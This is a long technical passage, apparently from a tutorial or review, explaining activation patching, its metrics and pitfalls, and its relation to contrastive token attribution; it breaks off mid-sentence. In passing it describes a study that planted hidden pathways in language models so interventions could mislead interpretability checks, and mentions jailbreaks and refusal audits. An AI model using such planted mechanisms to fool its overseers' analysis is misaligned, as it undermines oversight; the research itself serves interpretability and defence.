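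1. In the clean run, it processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the software stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt, and the software records the logits.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the software overwrites one activation with the stored value from the clean run. Every later step that reads this activation uses the new value.

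If the patched model favours "Paris" even though its prompt mentions the Colosseum, the patched activation carried landmark information that the model uses to answer.

Researchers repeat the third run for every activation they want to test. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads, so testing each on one pair of prompts takes 144 patched runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as a layer's whole vector at one position, before testing single MLPs and heads. A refinement called path patching passes the changed value to only one later component, which shows whether two components interact directly or through a third.

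### How much of the behaviour a patch restores

To put different prompts on the same scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch raised it by 3, and the gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 5, so the patch restored 0.6 of the behaviour.

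A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the full logit difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching every position of one layer always scores 1 if the two prompts have the same length, because all later layers depend on the prompt only through that layer. Patching the last layer's vector at the last position also always scores 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. A high score there shows that the model has computed its answer by that point, but doesn't show where it retrieved the fact.

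Scores can also exceed 1. If patching a whole vector raises the logit difference by 5, one part might raise it by 7 while the rest lowers it by 2. Patching only the first part would then score 1.4. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a method that learns which direction within a vector to copy, by training the direction to make the patched model give the other prompt's answer. On film reviews, a direction learned for a small Qwen model scored about 3. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole vector, most of the excess over 1 disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned part is not, by itself, stronger evidence that the part carries the concept.

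The formula becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If their logit differences are 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, a patch that raises the difference to 0.3 scores 2, although it has hardly changed the output. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards such pairs, keeping 229 of 256 on one task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) instead caps the most extreme scores.

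### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction by inserting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether the model stops favouring "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring clean activations "denoising" and inserting corrupted ones "noising", whether or not the experiment involves random noise. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

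The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B:

| How C works | Restoring clean A in the corrupted run | Inserting corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

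They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its stored value already reflects both words. Inserting corrupted values shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. A researcher who only restored activations would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

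This makes a patch that has no effect harder to interpret. The "Nobel" head carries relevant information but has no effect when restored alone. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts and uses the same two landmark prompts, explains that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that is only one possibility.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching one component can flip a decision even when removing any single component cannot. If several components each carry enough information, none of them is necessary. Some redundancy appears only after an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job, and cite a case in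 which they compensated for about 70% of the loss.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found such a disagreement in a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. The corrupted runs used an image of a different galaxy. The two directions agreed for the first block of layers but not for later blocks. Inserting the corrupted contribution of any single later block removed at most 3.6% of the accuracy gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Someone who tried only that direction might have concluded that the later blocks hardly mattered.

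Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two effects are related:

$$\text{restoring effect} = Y_{\text{corrupted} \leftarrow \text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{inserting effect} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean} \leftarrow \text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{inserting effect} = \text{restoring effect} + \text{interaction}$$

$Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and the arrow shows which run supplied the patched activation. In the landmark example, restoring the activation raised the logit difference from −2 to 1, an effect of 3. If inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference only from 3 to 2.5, that effect would be 0.5 and the interaction would be −2.5. A negative interaction means the activation matters less when the rest of the model is processing the clean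 prompt, as happens when other components can do the same job. A positive interaction means it matters more, as with the "Nobel" head.

Even if the two directions agreed, other explanations would still be possible. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the model's only refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

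### Corrupting with noise or with a similar token

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a version of patching that creates the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, such as "Eiffel Tower". The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. This works for any prompt and doesn't require a second landmark whose name has the same number of tokens. But the noisy prompt has no answer of its own to use as the foil in the logit difference.

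Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of corrupting a prompt with noise and replacing a token with a similar one. To test factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject's name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that the model retrieves facts in its early and middle MLPs. When they replaced the subject instead, the peak almost vanished. They also varied the number of neighbouring layers restored together, and noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

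Patching several layers together also made the peak larger. In the noise experiments, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak.

Noise does not always give the sharper result. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as pronounced as noise did, while on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda therefore claim only that the choice of corruption can change where a behaviour appears to be located, not that noise always exaggerates.

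### Finding the indirect object

Their other main experiment used the indirect object identification task. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that performs this task. Some of these heads detect that "John" is repeated. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the attention of the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name mover heads do the reverse, lowering the model's score for the right answer.

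Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" on 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time and flagged those whose effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of "Mary" as the measure, the two corruptions flagged different heads:

| Type of head | Heads of this type | Flagged with a replaced name | Flagged with noise |
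|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise removes the information and also disrupts the circuit itself. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, they showed the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

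Later work mostly supports this advice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a circuit-finding competition that paired every test prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, so that all entrants faced the same comparison. Some papers still use noise, for instance *Trust, but Don't Verify*.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases. Such a baseline can inflate scores. For example, if the clean and patched logit differences stay at 3 and 1 while the corrupted one falls from −2 to −7, the restored share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But all the paper's conclusions about the model's structure held when the experiments were repeated with neutral words instead of noise.

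The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model may still give the right answer with slightly less noise than usual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied the noise in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits changed. They recommend trying a range of noise levels and reporting how much the circuit changes.

Replacing a token keeps both prompts natural, but the patched run still mixes activations that would never normally occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions produce vectors unlike any the model computes on its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to test whether this can mislead researchers. The pathways stayed inactive on every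 ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the patched vector lay from ordinary ones did not reliably expose these cases, and in a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where one learned method depended on such neurons for about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement. That method was barred from using the main directions in the data, so the figure does not apply to ordinary patching. The check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

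### What the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of prompts changes what patching finds. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would instead reveal where the model represents the language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." reveals what determines the kind of fact the model retrieves. A component that recognises landmarks in general would do the same thing for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so patching between those two prompts would miss it.

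The same applies to the indirect-object task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every combination of corruption and measure. The name movers copy the names themselves, so they are easier to detect when the names change.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the corrupted prompt also affects how closely the two patching directions agree. They ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each direction and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

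With unrelated names, restoring one name mover's clean activation had an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, the largest of any head. Inserting its corrupted activation had an effect of only 0.294, ranking twelfth. An induction head ranked second when corrupted, but restoring it had an effect of only 0.020. This head helps detect the repeated name, and a prompt with three different names has no repetition for later heads to use.

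Closely matched prompts make the results look more consistent, but they can hide part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names and inserted corrupted activations, all four induction heads ranked outside the top 26. This result qualifies the advice to replace a token with a similar one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow changes to explore what a component does and a broad set of prompts to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

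Scores for single components also do not predict the effect of patching many at once. Inserting corrupted activations into the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but inserting them into all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted.

Results also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average. An average over many prompt pairs is therefore safer than a single striking example, and it should come with a measure of how much the scores vary.

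### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect by the logit difference instead of the probability of the right answer. One reason is that equal effects on both answers cancel, as they did for the word "from" in the "barking" example. Suppose the right answer, "Mary", and the wrong answer, "John", each have a logit of 2, and the only other token, "the", has a logit of 4. Restoring a head that promotes names in general might add 2 to both names' logits. The probability of "Mary" would then rise from 11% to 33% even though the head doesn't favor "Mary" over "John", while the logit difference would stay at zero.

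Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower this average by more than 0.03, because a probability cannot fall below zero. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be flagged. One of the negative name movers lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference identified it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover could be found using probability, though both could still be found using the logit difference.

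*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found a similar opposing component in models that choose between two software tools. An MLP tended to reduce the leading tool's advantage. Inserting its output from the corrupted run therefore widened the lead in the clean run, because that output pushed down the tool that was already behind. This effect was visible in the sign of the logit difference.

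A change in probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. This dependence can change where an effect seems to occur. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of a subject's name and at its middle tokens. When the corrupted prompt replaced the subject, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

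### What the logit difference misses

The logit difference ignores every token except the target and the foil. Suppose a patch gives "Paris" a logit of 4, "Rome" a logit of 3 and "the" a logit of 9. The logit difference is 1, so the patch would still score 0.6 in the earlier example. But the model would almost always print "the", and "Paris" would have a probability below 1%. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities for tasks where logits alone may mislead. Here that difference would be only 0.4 percentage points, which would reveal the problem.

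A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model. If it wipes out the model's preference between "Paris" and "Rome", the logit difference rises from −2 to 0 and the patch scores 0.4, even though it has restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately, to see whether the right answer's logit rose or only the wrong one's fell. They also suggest comparing several measures. One of these, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities of all tokens in two runs, so it would reflect the rise of "the", but it also reflects changes unrelated to the task.

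Other papers also check the model's top choice. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) tests whether a patch makes the correct answer the highest-scoring of four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternative answers from the original answer's logit, and counts how often a patch changes the top answer. These measures detect a rival among the listed options but can miss a token outside the list.

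Answers that span several tokens need a different measure. If the model writes one digit at a time, a clean answer of 125 and a corrupted answer of 175 both begin with "1", so the logit difference between their first tokens is zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and uses the difference between the two sums in the same normalised formula.

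## Where the two kinds of contrast coincide and where they differ

Researchers use contrastive token attribution and activation patching to answer different questions about the same prediction. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", contrastive token attribution addresses why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Activation patching addresses why the model preferred "barking" after that prompt but "crying" after "Can you stop the baby from". Philosophers have long studied both kinds of question, and their work helps explain what each method can show.

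### Two kinds of why-question

The computer scientist Tim Miller calls "why P rather than Q?" an alternative question. It concerns one situation, and its foil, Q, is something that could have happened in that situation but didn't. He calls "why P here but Q there?" a congruent question, which concerns two real situations with different outcomes. Miller defines both using structural models, which are sets of equations that link causes to effects. In both cases, an explanation has to identify a difference in causes.

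This requirement comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of Smith, who contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones, who did not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones did not have syphilis.

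The right explanation also depends on the comparison. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. But if other countries had the same drought and no famine, we need another cause to explain the difference, such as India's lack of food reserves.

Lipton likens this reasoning to a controlled experiment. Ideally, we would compare Smith with a Smith who had stayed healthy. Since we can't, we compare him with Jones, which holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. A corrupted prompt serves the same purpose but is a much closer match, because researchers can run the same model on two prompts that differ in a single word.

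The difference condition fits output contrasts less well. Lipton acknowledges that it applies easily only when there are two actual cases. There is only one actual case when we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, or why a model ranked "barking" above "crying" after a single prompt.

An earlier account by David Lewis, which Lipton criticises, is closer to what contrastive token attribution measures. Lewis held that we explain why an event happened rather than its foil by citing a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example was why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice, but his wish to be among friends doesn't, because he had good friends at both. In the dog prompt, "from" is like the friends because it supports both verbs, and "dog" is like the invitation.

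Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. Contrastive scores have the same weakness when we look at only one word. In a prompt that mentioned both a dog and a baby, "dog" could have a high score for "barking" over "crying" even if "baby" had an equally high score for "crying" over "barking". We would need both scores to see that they cancelled out.

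Activation patching uses both kinds of contrast when researchers measure its effect by a logit difference. In the experiment on landmarks, the input contrast is between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the output contrast is between "Paris" and "Rome". The foil is usually the answer to the corrupted prompt, so choosing that prompt also determines the foil. Researchers who measure only the probability of "Paris" use the input contrast alone.

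An output contrast for one model can become an input contrast for another. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores a reply to a prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the preferred of two possible chatbot replies as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input. If the reward model processes text from left to right, its activations on the shared prompt are the same for both replies, so patching them from one run into the other has no effect. The comparison can show where the reward model distinguishes a refusal from a compliant reply, but not which words of the request made one preferable.

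### One formula behind four methods

The two methods coincide at the embedding layer, where each activation still corresponds to a single prompt token. The following derivation is original, although each step is standard.

Let $LD(\boldsymbol{x})$ be the logit difference for a clean prompt with embeddings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and let $x'_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ in a corrupted prompt of the same length. Replacing only the $i$-th embedding has the effect

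$$E_i = LD(\boldsymbol{x}) - LD(\boldsymbol{x}_{i \leftarrow x'_i})$$

where the arrow marks the replacement. This is an activation patch that inserts a corrupted embedding into the clean run. A positive $E_i$ means that the original token favoured the target more than its replacement does.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) writes the effect of patching any activation $a$ as $M(a + \delta) - M(a)$, where $M$ is the output measure and $\delta$ is the change in the activation. It approximates this effect by the gradient of $M$ multiplied by $\delta$. At the embedding layer, $\delta$ is $x'_i - x_i$, so

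$$LD(\boldsymbol{x}_{i \leftarrow x'_i}) \approx LD(\boldsymbol{x}) + \nabla_{x_i} LD(\boldsymbol{x}) \cdot (x'_i - x_i)$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives the attribution patching estimate:

$$E_i \approx \nabla_{x_i} LD(\boldsymbol{x}) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

Now let $x'_i$ be the zero vector instead of a token from another prompt. The estimate becomes the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the embedding, which is exactly contrastive gradient × input. The first formula becomes the fall in the logit difference when the embedding is zero, which is contrastive erasure. The four methods therefore differ in only two respects:

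| Reference input | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Contrastive erasure | Contrastive gradient × input |
| Token from the corrupted prompt | Activation patching of the embedding | Attribution patching of the embedding |

Part of this link was already known. In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) describe seven attribution methods in terms of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by adding increasingly fine corrections. They prove that gradient × input is the first term of the expansion, with zero as the reference. Erasure also includes the later terms that involve only the erased input.

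For example, suppose the logit difference were the square of one number in an embedding, and that number were 3. Setting it to zero would lower the logit difference by 9. But the gradient at 3 is 6, so gradient × input estimates a drop of 18. Gradient estimates of patching effects can be just as far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27).

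*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares a broader range of methods, which attribute a model's behaviour to its inputs, its training data or its internal components. It argues that these methods differ more in what they are used to study than in how they work. It classifies erasure and activation patching together as direct perturbations, and gradient × input and attribution patching together as first-order gradient methods, which are the same pairs as in the two columns of the table. However, this classification groups methods by technique and does not show that one formula turns into another.

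The match also depends on the direction of patching. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of attribution patching that estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation by computing the gradient on the corrupted prompt. If every embedding in the corrupted prompt were zero, this version would compute the gradient at those zero embeddings, while gradient × input computes it on the real prompt, so the two would generally give different scores.

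Zhang and colleagues also consider the view that the fields should stay separate because each has developed its own goals and best practices. Above the embedding layer, the formulas still hold with any activation in place of $x_i$, and a zero reference gives what Heimersheim and Nanda call zero ablation. But there is a good reason to keep the methods apart there. An activation at "from" in the tenth layer can contain information from the whole prompt, so its score describes the importance of a place in the model, not of the word "from".

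### Two prompts and two tokens

In the additive example from the discussion of scoring methods, "from" contributed 4.0 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying". "Dog" contributed 2.0 and 0.2, and "stop" contributed 1.0 and 0.8. Suppose we replace "dog" with "baby", which contributes −1.0 to "barking" and 2.2 to "crying". There are now four logits to compare:

| Prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "barking" minus "crying" |
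|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you stop the dog from" | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "Can you stop the baby from" | 4.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Dog prompt minus baby prompt | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |

Contrastive token attribution divides the 2.0 in the first row among the words of the dog prompt. Contrasting the inputs while measuring only the logit of "barking" explains the 3.0 at the bottom of the "barking" column. Patching measured by the logit difference explains the 5.0 in the corner, which combines both contrasts.

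The scores for individual words depend on the reference:

| Token in the dog prompt | Score against zero | Score against the baby prompt |
|---|---|---|
| from | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0.2 | 0 |
| dog | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 5.0 |

"Dog" scores 5.0 when replaced with "baby", although the model's total preference for "barking" after the dog prompt is 2.0. Of this score, 1.8 comes from removing "dog" and 3.2 from adding "baby", which favours "crying". Reporting the 5.0 without naming the replacement would make "dog" seem more influential than it is.

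Only the input contrast removes a bias towards one token that is the same for both prompts. Suppose the model in the table slightly favoured "barking" after every prompt, which added 0.5 to its logit. The logit differences would become 2.5 and −2.5, but the gap between them would still be 5.0.

The output contrast removes effects that change both logits equally, which the input contrast leaves in. If "baby" also raised both verbs' logits by 1, the input contrast on "barking" alone would shrink from 3.0 to 2.0, but the logit difference would still change by 5.0.

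"Stop" scores 0.2 against zero but nothing against the baby prompt, because it appears in both prompts. It can still affect the output. Suppose "stop" and "dog" together added another 0.5 to the logit of "barking". Erasing "stop" from the dog prompt would then lower the logit difference by 0.7. But changing "dog" to "baby" would still give "stop" a score of zero, and "dog" would get the full change, which would rise to 5.5.

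This could mislead an auditor who compared a refused request to produce napalm with an accepted request to produce soap. "Produce" would score zero, even if the model would have accepted a request to describe napalm. To test whether the word matters, the auditor needs a second pair of prompts that differ in that word.

Deng and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem in image recognition. If the reference is a black image, white pixels differ greatly from it and tend to get high scores, while black pixels get low scores even when they make up the object. They therefore recommend a reference that differs from the input by a similar amount everywhere. Researchers deliberately break this rule when they write a corrupted prompt, keeping most of its words the same as in the clean prompt so that the scores reflect only the chosen difference.

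At the embedding layer, this makes patching almost useless for finding important words. If only one word differs, that word gets the entire score, and the researcher already knew which word it was. Patching becomes informative in later layers. The token "from" is the same in both prompts, but its later activations differ because they contain information about the dog or the baby. Patching these activations shows where in the model that information affects the answer. Contrastive token attribution with a zero reference is better for finding influential words that the researcher did not think to change.

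### Do similar prompts isolate a circuit?

Neel Nanda has argued that the main purpose of patching is to remove shared effects. A language model runs many circuits at once on any prompt. In the task about John and Mary, some circuits might detect that the text is English, others that the next word should be a name, and others that "John" is a more common name than "Mary". If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in which name is repeated, most of these circuits should behave the same way in both runs, so patching leaves them almost unchanged and isolates the circuit that identifies the right name. The logit difference also cancels the effect of circuits that promote names in general.

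The same reasoning explains why patching between two landmark prompts misses components that recognise landmarks in general. Researchers can hold these shared components fixed without knowing what they all are, as in Lipton's comparison of Smith and Jones.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) provides some evidence for this argument. Its method starts from a model's final vector and traces the computation backwards, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. It needs no second prompt, so it also finds components that do general work.

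On the task about John and Mary, Ferrando and Voita found most of the attention heads that earlier patching experiments had identified in GPT-2 small, along with several others that were active on almost every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when they subtracted each head's frequency on sentences with three different names, as Nanda's argument predicts. However, the experiment compared how often the heads were active and did not patch them.

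A second task shows how much the results depend on the choice of prompt. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier patching study had used a starting year ending in "01" for the corrupted prompt. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for comparing numbers were about as important with "01" as with the original year. The model still had to compare numbers, because "00" would have been wrong. When they changed the ending to "00", those heads became less important.

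Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a prompt a person has to choose. But their result doesn't show that patching with "01" would miss the comparison heads. Their measure records how often a head takes part in a prediction, whereas patching also responds to what the head carries. A head could be equally active for 1732 and 1701 while carrying "32" in one run and "01" in the other. Patching that head would then change the answer. The earlier study did find such heads with the "01" prompts.

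Results across several tasks are less favourable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They paired each prompt with a minimally changed version that had a different answer, and estimated the effect of patching each component. For each task, they formed a circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in the model's accuracy.

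Under one method of estimating patching effects, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing another task's. Under a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Both differences should have been much larger if the prompt pairs had isolated machinery for a single task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components under the first method, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared attention heads mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

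Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied greatly from prompt to prompt. With the first method, neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs.

These results are compatible with Nanda's argument, because patching a component and removing it test different things. An MLP might carry the difference between two answers and also do work that every task needs. Patching between similar prompts leaves the shared work largely intact, while setting the MLP to zero destroys both. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with averages, but averaging also removes any shared work that varies with the prompt. They also measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of a logit difference, so their scores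 could reflect components that make many possible answers more or less likely. Their results do show that a component can carry the difference between two prompts without being specific to the task.

A circuit can also fail to generalise within a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-2 chooses between singular and plural verbs. The circuit found on a sentence about senators scored 0.336 on that sentence, measured by the difference in probability between the two verb forms. On a sentence about teachers, the same circuit scored −0.224, meaning the wrong form was more probable, while the circuit found on that sentence scored 0.072. This is only one pair of examples, but it shows that the direction of an effect may not carry over from one sentence to another.

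*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid depending on a chosen prompt pair by using paraphrases instead of a corrupted prompt. It computes gradients for several wordings of the same task and looks for the directions they share. Unlike patching, which keeps what differs between two prompts, this method keeps what stays the same across many, including mechanisms that other tasks also use.

Across 12 tasks in two small models, the method identified broadly shared attention in the early layers and circuits for narrower families of tasks in the late layers. This supports Nanda's view that models contain many overlapping circuits, some general and some specialised. However, the paper tests its circuits by inserting corrupted activations, so its evaluation requires prompt pairs even though its search does not.

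### The route through the model

Even a well-matched pair of prompts may not show how information travels from one component to another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible arrangements of components A and B. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching of either component changes the output in both arrangements, so telling them apart requires path patching.

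Naming a foil doesn't solve this problem, because it changes only what we measure at the end of the run. "Dog" could get its score of 1.8 because an attention head copies information about the animal directly to the last position, or because an MLP combines "dog" with "stop" and a later head passes on the result. We couldn't distinguish these routes from the token score alone.

Patching part of an activation can create a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction within a vector. The patch may succeed because that direction combines two unrelated parts of the vector, one that distinguishes the two prompts and one that affects the output.

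Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted prompt, and later layers use only the second number. Copying the whole clean activation into the corrupted run has no effect on the output, because the second number stays at 0. If a researcher instead copies only the part along the direction (1, 1), the corrupted activation becomes (0, 1) and the output changes. It changes because the patch set the second number to 1, when it was 0 in both original runs, so the result doesn't show that the model stores the difference between the prompts along that direction.

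Token scores computed without any intervention are even weaker causal evidence. Gradient × input estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, and LRP divides the output among the words by fixed rules. Neither involves running the model on a changed input. If we replace "dog" with "baby" and run the model again, the change in the logit difference measures the effect of that replacement on that prompt. This is good evidence that the word matters, though it doesn't show the effect's route through the model.

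Erasure is also an intervention, but it is harder to interpret because a zero vector does not correspond to any word. The model may respond both to the absence of "dog" and to an input unlike anything it saw in training. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between prompts partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations than ablation does.

Establishing a route therefore takes several experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching a proposed circuit restores the behaviour, that removing the circuit destroys it, and that a simpler replacement preserves it. The effect should also hold on new prompts, and patching unrelated activations should serve as a control. Contrastive token scores can help researchers choose which words to change in these experiments. For instance, if "dog" has the highest score for "barking" over "crying",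 a researcher might build prompt pairs that differ in the animal and trace the difference through the layers.

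## Fast estimates of patching from gradients and relevance

Tracing a difference between two prompts through the layers takes a separate run of the model for every component a researcher patches. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but it has 32,491 connections between its components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Averaging over 100 prompt pairs multiplies the number of runs by 100. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patches from gradients and run only the patches that look important.

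### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Attribution patching works at any layer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as a linear approximation to the model around the corrupted run. The model runs once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, and the software stores the activations from both runs. A backward pass through the corrupted run then gives the gradient of the logit difference at every activation. For an activation $a$, the estimated effect of restoring its clean value is

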